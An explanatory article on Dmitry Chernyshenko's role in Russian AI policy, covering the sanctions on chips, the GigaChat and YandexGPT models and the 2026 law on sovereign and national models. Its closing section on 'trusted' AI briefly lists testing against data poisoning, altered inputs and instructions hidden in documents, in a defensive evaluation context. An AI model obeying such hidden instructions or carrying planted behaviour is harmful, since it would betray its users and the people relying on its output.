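# Dmitry Chernyshenko on technological sovereignty and domestic Russian AI models

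## Chernyshenko's office and the sanctions of 2022

Dmitry Chernyshenko is a deputy prime minister of Russia and, since the autumn of 2026, the member of the government with the widest responsibility for artificial intelligence. He has been a deputy prime minister since 21 January 2020, when President Vladimir Putin appointed the cabinet of Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin. Before that he led the organising committee of the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the Kontinental Hockey League and the media company Gazprom-Media. In office he has argued for technological sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to keep using and developing the technology it needs when foreign suppliers withdraw. Many foreign suppliers withdrew from Russia in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

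A Russian deputy prime minister usually coordinates the ministries in a set of fields and answers to the prime minister for the results, while ministers write the rules and run the programmes. Maksut Shadayev has headed the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media since January 2020, and Chernyshenko was the deputy prime minister above him until May 2024. Chernyshenko's office therefore spoke for the government on AI in the first months of the sanctions. In July 2022 it forecast that the number of domestic AI products in use in Russian industry would double by 2024, according to Interfax's *Number of domestic AI solutions implemented in Russia to double by 2024*. The office also expected Russia to gain about 10,000 AI specialists a year.

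### What a large language model needs

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. In the main stage of training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and the software repeats the adjustment over trillions of tokens.

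The arithmetic explains why chips matter so much. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers do this work on GPUs, chips that perform very many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for the purpose when the sanctions began, has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, one A100 would need some 1,600 years, and 2,000 of them would need almost ten months. Newer chips shorten the wait several times over, so a developer who cannot buy the next generation falls behind even if all the old equipment keeps working.

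Besides chips, developers need plenty of decent text, including enough Russian for a model meant for Russian users, and engineers who can keep thousands of GPUs working together for months. They also need electricity. The chips alone draw about 0.8 megawatts in a cluster of 2,000 A100s, not counting the servers around them or the cooling. After training, the model still uses chips and power each time it answers a question. Developers can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download, run and adapt, but they still bear the cost of running it.

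### What Russia lost access to in 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began, the US Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on exports of semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment and other listed technology to Russia, and announced that it would refuse most applications. The controls also covered many goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US control if the factory used certain American software or equipment, as practically every maker of advanced chips does. The European Union adopted restrictions the next day, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea joined in.

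Elbrus and Baikal, the best-known Russian processors, were designed in Russia but manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which stopped supplying Russia within days of the sanctions. Other foreign companies then withdrew one after another, some because the law required it and others by choice.

| Date | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 February 2022 | United States, European Union | Exports of advanced chips, computers and related technology |
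| 2 March 2022 | Oracle, SAP | New business with Russian users of their databases and business software |
| Early March 2022 | Intel, AMD, Nvidia | Shipments of processors and GPUs |
| 4 March 2022 | Microsoft | New sales of all products and services |
| 8 March 2022 | Amazon Web Services | New cloud accounts from Russia and Belarus |
| 26 August 2022 | United States | Unlicensed exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to Russia and China |
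| October 2022 | Nvidia | Its remaining activities in Russia |
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Cloud products for existing Russian corporate customers |

GPUs already in Russian data centres kept working after the sanctions of 2022. Cloud providers at first turned away only new customers. Microsoft closed its cloud products to existing corporate customers two years later, after the EU had banned the supply of business-management software in December 2023. Published research and open-weight models remained available throughout. But from the spring of 2022, Russian developers could no longer expand in the normal way, by ordering the newest chips in bulk from the manufacturer, with support, or renting them by the hour from a foreign cloud. They had to rely on the equipment they had, purchases through intermediaries in third countries, and whatever Russian industry could make.

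These losses came just before language models became a mass product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in Russia, so Russian companies had no official American competitor at home. They also lacked a regular supply of the hardware that American companies were building on.

### Sber, Yandex and the national strategy

Sber and Yandex dominate the Russian side. Sber, which used the brand name Sberbank until 2020, is the country's largest bank and is majority-owned by the state. Under its chief executive, German Gref, it has also become a technology group. The United States imposed sanctions on Sber on 6 April 2022, freezing its American assets and barring Americans from dealing with it. Sber released its language model GigaChat in April 2023, and Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, released YandexGPT in May. Yandex had a Dutch parent company until July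 2024, when the parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors.

Sber drafted Russia's first national AI strategy, which covers the period to 2030 and which Putin approved by decree on 10 October 2019. The decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of Russia, 2019), required the government to draft a federal AI project, report to Putin on progress every year and allocate money in the budgets for 2020 to 2030. A month later Sber held the first AI Journey, its annual Moscow conference, where Putin and his ministers have since made many of their announcements about AI. Officials who speak there are guests of a company that builds AI models, sells them to the state and helps write AI policy.

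Putin revised the strategy in early 2024 with a 40-page decree, as Werner (2024) reported in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*. The decree required the government to bring AI development into a national project, the Russian term for a large spending programme with fixed targets, by 1 July of that year. On 27 November 2026 Chernyshenko told AI Journey that the government would update the strategy again, a day after Putin had proposed it. According to the state news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ), in *Чернышенко анонсировал актуализацию стратегии развития ИИ в России* (2026), the document runs to 2036. Chernyshenko still cited a target for 2030 of at least 11.2 trillion roubles in cumulative additional GDP from the use of AI.

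### Who has been responsible for AI since May 2024

Chernyshenko lost most of the digital portfolio in the reshuffle after Putin's fifth inauguration. On 11 May 2024 the government announced that digital development would pass to Dmitry Grigorenko, deputy prime minister and head of the government's staff. Grigorenko was a former deputy head of the Federal Tax Service and, according to Interfax (2024), had become deputy prime minister on the same day as Chernyshenko, 21 January 2020. Shadayev stayed on as minister. Mishustin's press secretary, Boris Belyakov, presented the change as a new phase rather than a demotion. In the translation by IEU Monitoring (2024), he credited Chernyshenko with the IT industry's fast growth under sanctions and added, "Now the implementation of the created platforms and mechanisms is required."

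The official list of duties followed on 20 May and gave AI research and use to different deputies. Chernyshenko remained responsible for supporting AI research and development, training AI specialists, and higher education and science, according to Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024). He also received schools and youth policy, on top of sport, tourism and relations with religious organisations. His authority over Shadayev's ministry shrank to mass communications and the media. Grigorenko had the rest, including the use of digital technology in public administration and the main branches of the economy.

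Later appointments followed the same division of responsibilities. In June 2025 the government decided to set up an AI Development Center to identify successful AI applications and spread them through the economy and the civil service. It put Grigorenko in charge of coordinating the center, as www1.ru reported in *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025). Chernyshenko continued to speak about national strategy and the state-funded AI research centres at universities and institutes. Skoltech (2026), a technology university in Moscow, reported that members of its AI centre, including the head of its natural language processing laboratory, were among the scientists the government honoured in February 2026 for work in the fields he oversaw. Chernyshenko also headed the government's Coordination Centre, which hosted a session on basic AI research.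 At that session, HSE University and Sber presented the first results of a forecasting study to inform a single national programme of AI research.

So the date of a statement by Chernyshenko matters. Between May 2024 and October 2026 he was responsible for Russian AI science and the supply of graduates. Any statement he made in that period about language models in government offices concerned an area that was Grigorenko's responsibility.

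That arrangement ended in October 2026, when Putin released Grigorenko from the government. On 30 October Mishustin divided up the vacant duties. Most went to Grigorenko's successor as head of the government staff, Irina Okladnikova, while the digital agenda returned to Chernyshenko, according to the business daily Kommersant's *Михаил Мишустин распределил обязанности между вице-премьерами* (Коммерсантъ, 2026). Chernyshenko now oversees the national project on the data economy, the digital transformation of the state (apart from inspections and supervision) and policy on introducing and applying AI, according to the state broadcaster Vesti's *Чернышенко расширил полномочия и будет курировать цифровизацию России* (Мамров, 2026). He kept his earlier fields, so one deputy prime minister again oversees both research and use.

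### The task force

At the AI Journey conference on 19 November 2025, Putin called for a headquarters, or task force, above the ministries to direct the whole AI field, and for a national plan to introduce generative AI in every industry and region. *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*, by the Moscow law firm KKMP, connects the plan to the strategy's GDP target.

The task force was formed on 26 February 2026 as a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. Putin named Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, as co-chairs. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists members including Shadayev, Gref, the ministers of defence, finance and economic development, the director of the FSB security service and a former Yandex executive. Putin also ordered regional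 leaders to form their own commissions by 1 June. In March Mishustin added a subcommittee within the government, headed by Grigorenko, to coordinate the use of AI in the economy, social services and administration. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026) describes the result as a three-tier system.

The commission's job, to propose measures for Russia's "technological leadership" in AI, overlaps closely with what a language model requires. *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, from the state agency TASS, lists foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), computing capacity, the electronic components for that capacity and the electricity to run it. The list omits training data and skilled staff. Skilled staff were Chernyshenko's responsibility at the time, but he had no seat on the commission. Grigorenko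 and Oreshkin still chaired it at its second meeting in July, according to *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (President of Russia, 2026).

On 26 November 2026, exactly nine months after the AI commission was created, Putin signed a decree that removed Grigorenko and made Chernyshenko co-chair in his place, Kommersant reported in *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). The tabloid site Life.ru added in *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026) that Chernyshenko had also taken over the government's subcommittee. Grigorenko, who had overseen the state's use of AI for two years, had gone to Sberbank, one of the state's main AI suppliers, as a deputy chairman of its management board. Sberbank's chief executive also sits on the commission.

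## What Chernyshenko means by technological sovereignty

Chernyshenko seems never to have defined technological sovereignty in his public remarks on AI; a search found no definition. His meaning has to be inferred from what he has praised, promised and funded since 2022, which is mostly research, graduates and economic growth. The sharpest warnings about foreign technology come from Putin and Mishustin.

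### His statements from 2022 to 2024

He made his clearest remark on the sanctions in the spring of 2022, when he told a digital economy council attached to the upper house of parliament that sanctions had not changed Russia's priorities but had sped up work on newly found gaps in production. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a newsletter from an American research organisation, summarised the speech in May. Chernyshenko was speaking about Digital Professions, a programme of discounted IT courses for more than 50,000 people that year, so the remark is evidence of his view of IT policy in general rather than of AI models.

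He discussed AI itself mostly in terms of its economic effect. In July 2022 his office estimated the effect of large-scale adoption at 1% of GDP a year, Interfax reported. At AI Journey that November, he said he expected "exactly 1 trillion rubles" of extra growth within a couple of years, according to Interfax's *AI implementation in Russia's economy to bring 1-trln-ruble effect in coming years* (2022). He also said that adoption was close to 20% among medium-sized and large companies in certain industries, with transport in the lead.

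The heads of six state-funded AI research centres presented their work at the same conference. The centres are at HSE University, Skoltech, ITMO University, Innopolis University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (Skoltech, 2023). The government had given them grants in 2021, and HSE researcher Alexey Naumov said they had asked it to extend its support from 2024 to 2030 (HSE University, *HSE Researchers Contribute to Artificial Intelligence Journey Conference*). They had also raised 2.5 billion roubles from private investors, according to ITMO University. Chernyshenko has discussed these centres at nearly every AI Journey since.

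In May 2023 he told TASS that about 800 Russian companies worked in AI and that the country's scientific base gave it high potential to create its own know-how. He described GigaChat, YandexGPT and Sber's image generator Kandinsky 2.1 as already "full-fledged". No remarks by him from AI Journey 2023 were found. Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023) summarised Putin's attack on Western models as "xenophobic", which dominated the coverage that year.

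In February 2024 Chernyshenko welcomed guests to a Moscow forum on digital sovereignty "as the Basis for Long-Term International Cooperation". He pointed to Russia's own satellites and to domestic neural networks in government services, according to www1.ru's *Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko* (2024). www1.ru's *Economic Impact of AI Implementation Assessed in Russia* reports that in May, as a candidate for another term, he told the State Duma, the lower house, that the government was working to create a "regulatory paradise" for AI developers. He was offering light rules, and the reported remark doesn't limit them to models built without foreign parts. The promise was also odd coming from him, because most digital policy was just then passing to Grigorenko.

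At AI Journey 2024 he led a session on the six centres, whose first three-year cycle was ending. HSE University's *HSE'S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ* reports that he announced a new competition for 2025. The winners would develop and adapt large foundation models for use in the economy, and work towards "strong AI", meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The word "adapt" is important because a team can adapt a model trained abroad.

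### AI Journey 2025 and 2026

On 21 November 2025 Chernyshenko presented 13 research teams, chosen through competitions run by the Ministry of Economic Development, as part of the Russian elite in AI. He also described an international foresight exercise in which scientists from 36 countries met for 25 sessions over a year to forecast where the field was going, and agreed on ten areas for AI science. The newest Russian centres were to work entirely within those areas, and a fourth round of grants would follow. By his account, foreign scientists had helped set the agenda for research that the Russian state pays for. TASS's *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project*, which quotes his press service, does not name the countries or give the number of scientists from each, so it is hard to know how much the foreign scientists contributed.

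In the same speech he said, "Russia has its own path." He was talking about whom Russia works with and on what terms, not declaring self-reliance. He went on to say that scientists joining Russia showed by doing so that they shared its values, and he recalled the thousands of doctors from Asia, Africa and the Middle East whom the Soviet Union had trained. He did not say in that passage where chips or code should come from.

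At AI Journey on 27 November 2026, Chernyshenko announced the update of the national strategy and said that AI was becoming smarter, more autonomous and, above all, cheaper. He cited some estimates that the cost of using a comparable model in Russia had fallen over the year, but Prime reported no figure or source for them. He expected lower costs to spread adoption and make companies' growth depend less on staff size. He also mentioned in passing that the cabinet was trying to hand whole processes to AI agents.

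He then credited the research centres with about 30 registered software solutions in generative AI, large language models and narrower fields. The state agency RIA Novosti put "more than 30" in its headline, but "about 30" is safer because the agency quoted him as saying that, in *Чернышенко раскрыл, сколько решений в ИИ разработано в России* (2026). Kashevarova (2026), in *В России зарегистрировали около 30 решений в областях ИИ, сообщил Чернышенко*, gives two of his examples: a "digital universe" from MIPT, in which users can change the conditions under which objects move, and compact models from the Moscow institute AIRI that find answers twice as fast as large ones. Registering a program normally establishes who owns it, but doesn't test its quality or whether it would run without foreign components.

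At the conference, Chernyshenko also said that AI was unlikely to fully replace scientists in the near future, Life.ru reported. He added that Russia had experience of international work in AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Has International Work Experience in AI* (2026).

### What the GDP target measures

The strategy's target of 11.2 trillion roubles, the figure Chernyshenko has repeated most, is a cumulative sum of additional GDP:

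$$G = \sum_{t=t_0}^{2030} \left(Y_t - Y_t^{0}\right)$$

where $Y_t$ is Russian GDP in year $t$ and $Y_t^{0}$ is what GDP would have been that year without AI. Nobody can observe $Y_t^{0}$, so the result depends on a model of an economy that does not exist. In his reported remarks Chernyshenko has given neither the starting year $t_0$ nor the method, nor has he said whether the roubles are adjusted for inflation.

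The figure of 11.2 trillion roubles was first presented as a forecast for favourable conditions and later as a minimum. TASS's *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln due to massive introduction* reported in September 2023 that the forecast from Chernyshenko's office assumed "maximum investments over 5 years". At about the same time, Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI* reported that Mishustin had announced federal AI funding of 5.2 billion roubles for 2024. That was roughly $54 million at the exchange rate TASS used, so most of any "maximum" would have had to come from companies. In May 2024 the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research*, an account of a meeting that Chernyshenko chaired, put the effect at "up to" 11.2 trillion. By November 2026 he was calling it "at least"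 11.2 trillion, Prime reported.

His other figures are hard to reconcile with the target. He told the Duma in May 2024 that the effect so far had passed 1 trillion roubles. If he was using the same measure, AI would have to add about 1.5 trillion a year until 2030 to reach the target. But in 2022 his office forecast an annual effect of 1% of GDP, which was about 2 trillion roubles in 2024, and seven years at that level would overshoot the target. He had also said that companies using AI contributed more than 22 trillion roubles to GDP in 2021 alone. That figure can only be the entire output of companies that made any use of AI, and they would have produced most of it anyway.

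Even an accurate value of $G$ would not measure independence. Suppose a steelmaker adds 1 billion roubles to GDP using a Chinese open-weight model. $G$ rises by 1 billion, as it would if the model were GigaChat. If the state then makes the steelmaker switch to a Russian model that adds only 800 million, the country may become more independent while $G$ falls. The target therefore rewards adopting whichever model works best, which conflicts with sovereignty where foreign models are better. A measure of sovereignty would have to estimate how many services would keep running, and for how long, if foreign suppliers left.

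### Import substitution, self-sufficiency and isolation

Officials and reporters often use "sovereignty" loosely for several policies, though a state can pursue one without the others. One of these is import substitution, which means replacing foreign products with domestic ones, usually through subsidies and purchasing rules, and is most naturally measured by market share. Mishustin was speaking of import substitution in June 2022 when he admitted, as CNA reported, that less than a quarter of the technology in Russian enterprises was Russian-made. Yuri Borisov, then the deputy prime minister for the defence industry, aimed for "100% import substitution" in electronics by 2024. Chernyshenko shared responsibility with Borisov for the state's electronics plan, but CNA attributed the 100% goal to Borisov.

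Chernyshenko came closest to import substitution when his office forecast that the number of domestic AI products in industry would double, but that could happen even if the use of foreign products grew faster. His research centres belong to a different approach, which Russian scientists and officials debated at Skoltech in May 2025. This approach builds on the country's own basic research to reach results that others do not have yet. Skoltech's *Frontiers of Progress plenary advocates technological leadership* (2025) contrasts it with copying foreign technology.

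Self-sufficiency would go further than either policy and require Russia to make everything itself, from chips to training software. Isolation would mean cutting off contact altogether. Chernyshenko's support for international research rules out isolation as his aim. The government invited scientists from 36 countries to help choose its AI research topics.

The test reveals less about self-sufficiency. No government can withdraw a published paper, so Russia can take part in open science without becoming vulnerable to a supplier, and still try to exclude every foreign chip and model from its data centres. Chernyshenko's openness is also conditional. He offered cooperation to those who believe in AI "for the sake of real progress", and his historical examples were all of Russians teaching or helping others. At most, this shows that he wants Russian research with foreign partners chosen by Russia.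 It is still unclear how much foreign technology he would allow that research to depend on.

### How Putin and Mishustin put it

Putin has been much blunter. At AI Journey on 19 November 2025 he said, "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," and called the matter one of "state, technological, and, I would say, value-based sovereignty", in TASS's translation. He wanted Russia to have a full range of its own generative AI products, starting with national language models, both large general ones and small industry-specific ones. Bryanski (2025), reporting for Reuters, took him to mean that dependence on foreign language models was unacceptable. However, "critical dependence" may not cover the use of a foreign product that a state could replace within a week.

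Chernyshenko went further at a Kremlin meeting on AI and defence in April 2026. According to www1.ru (2026), he called for the "most sovereign" domestic products, with the full cycle of developing and training foundation models carried out without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. This is close to self-sufficiency, at least in software.

He described the danger more concretely in his speech at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. He said Russia must not again be in a position where someone abroad can press a button and everything stops working, and recalled that its partners had at a certain point "simply left". He saw no less danger in foreigners covertly using a program for their own ends. Russia therefore had to control the safety, quality and behaviour of its sovereign models itself, Kommersant reported. This went further than his emphasis in 2025 on owning the technology.

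Putin also said that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes those values on to millions of people and shapes their minds. This concern is separate from security of supply. It would apply to a foreign model that nobody could ever switch off, and might not apply to a Russian model trained entirely on rented foreign chips. He proposed that scientific and cultural institutions digitise more material so that developers could train models in Russian values. That would give whoever selects the material the same influence he fears from abroad. No similar statement by Chernyshenko turned up. When Chernyshenko spoke of shared values in 2025, he was referring to the scientists who were joining Russia.

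Mishustin's version is closer to Chernyshenko's. On 6 October 2026 he said that Russia's digital sovereignty and competitiveness both depended on creating its own AI technology, according to the business daily Vedomosti's *Мишустин назвал создание технологий ИИ вопросом суверенитета* (2026). These two goals conflict whenever the foreign product is better.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the statements of the three men amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

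1. Foreign suppliers can withdraw.
2. The Russian state and economy will come to depend on AI.
3. Russian models can be good enough to do the work.
4. So the state should fund Russian models and prefer them to foreign ones.

Putin and Mishustin make most of the argument that foreign suppliers can withdraw. Chernyshenko acknowledged in 2022 that sanctions had exposed gaps, but he was talking about IT in general, and a search found no warning from him about the withdrawal of an AI model. The withdrawals of 2022 strongly support the argument, but it treats all foreign technology alike. A cloud provider can close an account overnight, whereas a developer in Moscow who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever its maker decides. The suppliers also left because Russia had invaded Ukraine, so the risk depends partly on what the Russian government does next.

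Chernyshenko supports the claim about dependence on AI. In 2023 he called AI the main component of ambitious projects in many fields, and in 2024 he repeated Putin's demand that Russia lead in applying AI across all areas of life. The objection is that the government is creating this dependence by choice. Each process it hands to an AI system adds a point of failure, even if the supplier is Russian. A ministry whose staff could still do the work without AI would be safer from a cut-off than one with a domestic model and no fallback.

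He also vouches for the quality of Russian models, but gives little evidence. He called three products "full-fledged" in 2023 without defining the term, and the figure of 30 registered solutions doesn't measure their quality. Whether a model is good enough depends on the task, since one that reliably sorts citizens' letters may be bad at writing software. The standard also rises as foreign models improve, so a model that was good enough in 2023 may not be now.

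Of the conclusion's two parts, funding domestic technology and preferring it over foreign products, Chernyshenko has plainly endorsed only the funding. He has announced grants, centres and competitions year after year. His colleagues have made more of the case for preferring Russian products. Mishustin, for example, announced lower income tax in June 2022 for companies that adopt innovative domestic technology. The Russian journalist Andrey Annenkov objected that year, in an opinion piece summarised by CNA, that such broad support for the IT industry would attract unqualified people and lower the quality of its work. Purchasing preferences carry a further risk, because a supplier with a guaranteed buyer has less reason to improve.

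Even if all three premises are true, they justify only having something that works when foreign suppliers leave. That could equally be a model trained from scratch in Russia or a stored copy of a foreign open-weight model, with Russian engineers who know how to adapt it and enough spare chips to run it. Justifying a Russian foundation model specifically requires a further reason, such as Putin's concern about values or his fear of covert use.

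## Domestic, sovereign and trusted models

In February 2024, Chernyshenko told the Moscow forum on digital sovereignty that Russia ranked fourth in the world by number of generative AI models and in the top ten for total supercomputer power, www1.ru reported. He also said that 80% of foreign digital products already had Russian equivalents.

In the reported speech he gave neither a source for the fourth place nor a rule for counting models. Depending on the rule, a company that releases a model in four sizes and updates each one twice in a year could add one model to the count or twelve. A count would also give a model that a Russian company trained from scratch the same weight as a lightly adapted copy of a Chinese one, because the term "domestic model" covers anything a Russian organisation has developed, whatever the origin of its parts. A country could therefore climb the ranking by adapting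 foreign models without becoming more independent. A count also does not reflect quality. In September 2026 Sber's Gref and Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, acknowledged that Russia lagged behind China and the United States, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли* (2026).

In November 2026, Chernyshenko said the cabinet was trying to hand whole processes to AI agents, systems in which a model plans a series of steps and carries them out with other software. This is more ambitious than the neural networks in government services that he spoke of in 2024. "We are trying to do it fairly successfully," he said, according to Prime, which reported no figures or model names. Agents need far more reliable models than chatbots do, because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and nobody checks its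 work, it completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^n$. At 98% per step, it completes a 20-step process without a mistake about two times in three.

### GigaChat and YandexGPT

Mishustin said in January 2025 that Russia had "two of its own major language models" (TASS's translation, *Russia has two of its own AI language models*, 2025). He presumably meant GigaChat and YandexGPT, the two that Chernyshenko had praised by name in 2023. Their makers have since taken different approaches.

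Sber trained GigaChat itself but borrowed from a foreign design. Its developers have acknowledged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 inspired it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), which relied on an investigation by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. *GigaChat Family*, a paper by the developers Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, describes a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing component picks a few of many sub-networks to process each token. In November 2025 Sber released the weights of two newer versions, GigaChat Ultra Preview and GigaChat Lightning, under an open-source licence, as IT Brief UK's *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (2025) reported. Ultra Preview has about 702 billion parameters but uses only about 36 billion per token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run.

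Yandex has borrowed more. Developers normally start training with random parameters, but Yandex started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the finished weights of Qwen-2.5-32B-base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Yandex documentation quoted by bne IntelliNews. YandexGPT 5 Pro came out a few weeks after Mishustin's remark. Yandex started its newer Alice AI model from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and said this cut training time by an order of magnitude.

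The difference matters for any claim of independence. Sber took ideas from a published design but did all the training itself, while Yandex started from a model Alibaba had already trained, which included whatever Alibaba's engineers had put into the data. Both companies can keep what they already have, but Yandex would need either another open release or far more computing power to make its next big step.

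The AI Alliance, a Russian industry association to which Yandex belongs, nevertheless maintains that its members built their language models from the beginning "as a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers", citing Russian infrastructure, computing power and engineering teams. This fairly describes who operates the models, but it does not match Yandex's own account of where the weights came from.

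### How the 2026 law defines the two categories

The government's first draft of the bill would have excluded both companies' methods. In March 2026 Shadayev's ministry proposed that a model could count as sovereign or national only if Russian citizens or companies created it entirely in Russia, from Russian data, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). The oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon and others objected. They warned that the rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time it takes to bring products to market. They also said that all Russian developers used foreign components and open datasets, and that there was too little freely available Russian text to train on. The government dropped the data restriction in May, as National Capital's *Government Policy in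 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. In June it cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and changed the title to refer to support instead of state regulation, according to SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026).

The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July, and the government published the signed law on 26 July. It took effect on 1 September, but the rules on the two categories apply from 1 March 2027. The law was Grigorenko's project, and Chernyshenko took over its implementation in October.

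The law applies to "large foundation models", which must have at least 1 billion parameters, suit many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a briefing from the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, sets out the criteria for each status.

| Criterion | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company in which the state or Russian citizens without a second citizenship control more than 50% of the votes | Same |
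| Handling of queries and data | In data centres in Russia that a Russian entity owns | Same |
| Content | Confirmed compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Same |
| Control over the model | The developer carries out development and sets and changes the model's characteristics at every stage | The developer sets and changes the "essential characteristics", such as structure, software and adjustable parameters |
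| Origin | The developer can fully reproduce the development process, including training | Components must have an open-source licence |

Officials have described the sovereign category more strictly than this. Grigorenko's office said that such a model must be "fully developed in Russia", according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Григоренко: Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ* (Капранов, 2026). After Putin signed the law, the same government newspaper reported in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* that sovereign models could use only domestic components (Гончарук, 2026). The criteria in Pepeliaev Group's account instead require the developer to be able to repeat the work, which it could do with a foreign tool it has stored and knows how to maintain.

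The gap affects practically every AI developer, because developers worldwide train their models with PyTorch, a free software library that began at the American company Meta. If "only domestic components" includes such libraries, hardly any existing model can be sovereign. That reading would fit Chernyshenko's April 2026 call for models developed without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. The ministry opened its draft implementing rules to public comment on 27 November, but the summary in Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026) doesn't settle the question. It only repeats that sovereign models are fully domestic, while national ones may use foreign components and open code.

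### Two test cases

If a Russian company trains a model from scratch on Nvidia GPUs in its own Moscow data centre, the model can still be sovereign, because none of the criteria above concerns where the chips come from. The law regulates who owns the data centre and where it is, even though the chips are what foreign governments have blocked.

The reproducibility condition could make chips relevant again. To repeat the training, the developer needs the data, the code, the settings and thousands of working GPUs for months. A company that could do this when it registered the model might be unable to five years later, once its chips had worn out and it could not replace them. If officials check only at registration, they learn only whether the company has the equipment at that time. Regular checks would make the condition a real measure of technological sovereignty, but also much harder to meet.

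A model that a Russian company has built on Qwen's weights, as Yandex did, cannot be sovereign under the reproducibility rule. Alibaba published the weights but not the full training data, so nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the first and most expensive part of the training. The model could well be national, because Alibaba released both of the Qwen models that Yandex used under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The remaining doubt concerns the "essential characteristics", because Yandex changes the parameters through further training but inherits at least part of the structure. The draft rules appear to reduce this doubt. According to Life.ru, they require developers to keep the ability to change key characteristics themselves, and anyone who holds the weights can do that.

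Unnamed sources also said in June that Sber's model met the sovereign criteria and Yandex's met the national ones, SecurityLab reported. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software group InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian IT industry, said that the law would cement a monopoly of these two market leaders, according to bne IntelliNews. The law firm Firm.One warned in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that developers with state support and reserved markets could face scrutiny from the competition authority as dominant companies.

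### Benefits and reserved markets

Both categories give priority access to state support, but the law leaves the government to decide what that support will be. Izvestia's *Промпт перемен* (Белый, 2026) reported plans for simpler paperwork and favourable terms for renting data-centre capacity. Developers of either kind of model may also train it on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are openly accessible. Under the draft rules, they could use state data, except personal information and legally protected secrets, and request datasets that do not exist yet.

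These benefits are no larger for a sovereign model than for a national one. A company that can get the same help by adapting Qwen has little financial reason to spend many times more on training from scratch. The state would have to create that reason through its purchasing.

The government may now define cases in which users can run only sovereign models, only national ones, or either, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The article gives government information systems as an example of a sensitive area. Grigorenko's office wanted to start with the most important facilities in critical infrastructure, a legal category that includes power grids, banks and hospitals. In November 2026 Shadayev also called for priority use of these models in education, health care and public administration, the magazine Profil (2026) reported. Such rules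 go beyond the funding that Chernyshenko has endorsed, and he is now the deputy prime minister who will oversee them.

The state has not yet certified any model as sovereign or national, including whichever ones run the cabinet's AI agents today. Shadayev expects the first candidates in spring 2027, with at least two sovereign models and many more national ones, according to RB.RU's *В России появится нескольких суверенных ИИ-моделей* (Черников, 2026).

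### What "trusted" means

Trusted AI (*doverennyi*) is the official term for AI that the authorities judge secure and reliable enough for sensitive uses. The term refers to how a system behaves, so in principle a foreign model could qualify and a Russian one might not. The Russian standard GOST R 59276-2020 defines trust as the confidence of users, and where necessary of regulators, that a system can perform its functions with the required quality. The national strategy, as Putin revised it in February 2024, is much stricter. It requires trusted technologies to meet safety standards, to be objective, non-discriminatory and ethical, and to exclude any possibility of harm to people, their basic rights or the interests of society and the state.

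Nobody can demonstrate that last condition for a language model, because users can type in anything. Testers can only look for failures. They search the training data for examples that an attacker has planted, scan the software libraries for vulnerabilities, and try to mislead the finished model with altered inputs or with instructions hidden in a document. The Ivannikov Institute, which hosts one of the six research centres that Chernyshenko has promoted, specialises in this field. If a model passes all $n$ independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar inputs is below roughly $3/n$, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. Even below that rate, an agent that handles a million documents could fail hundreds of times. The estimate also doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

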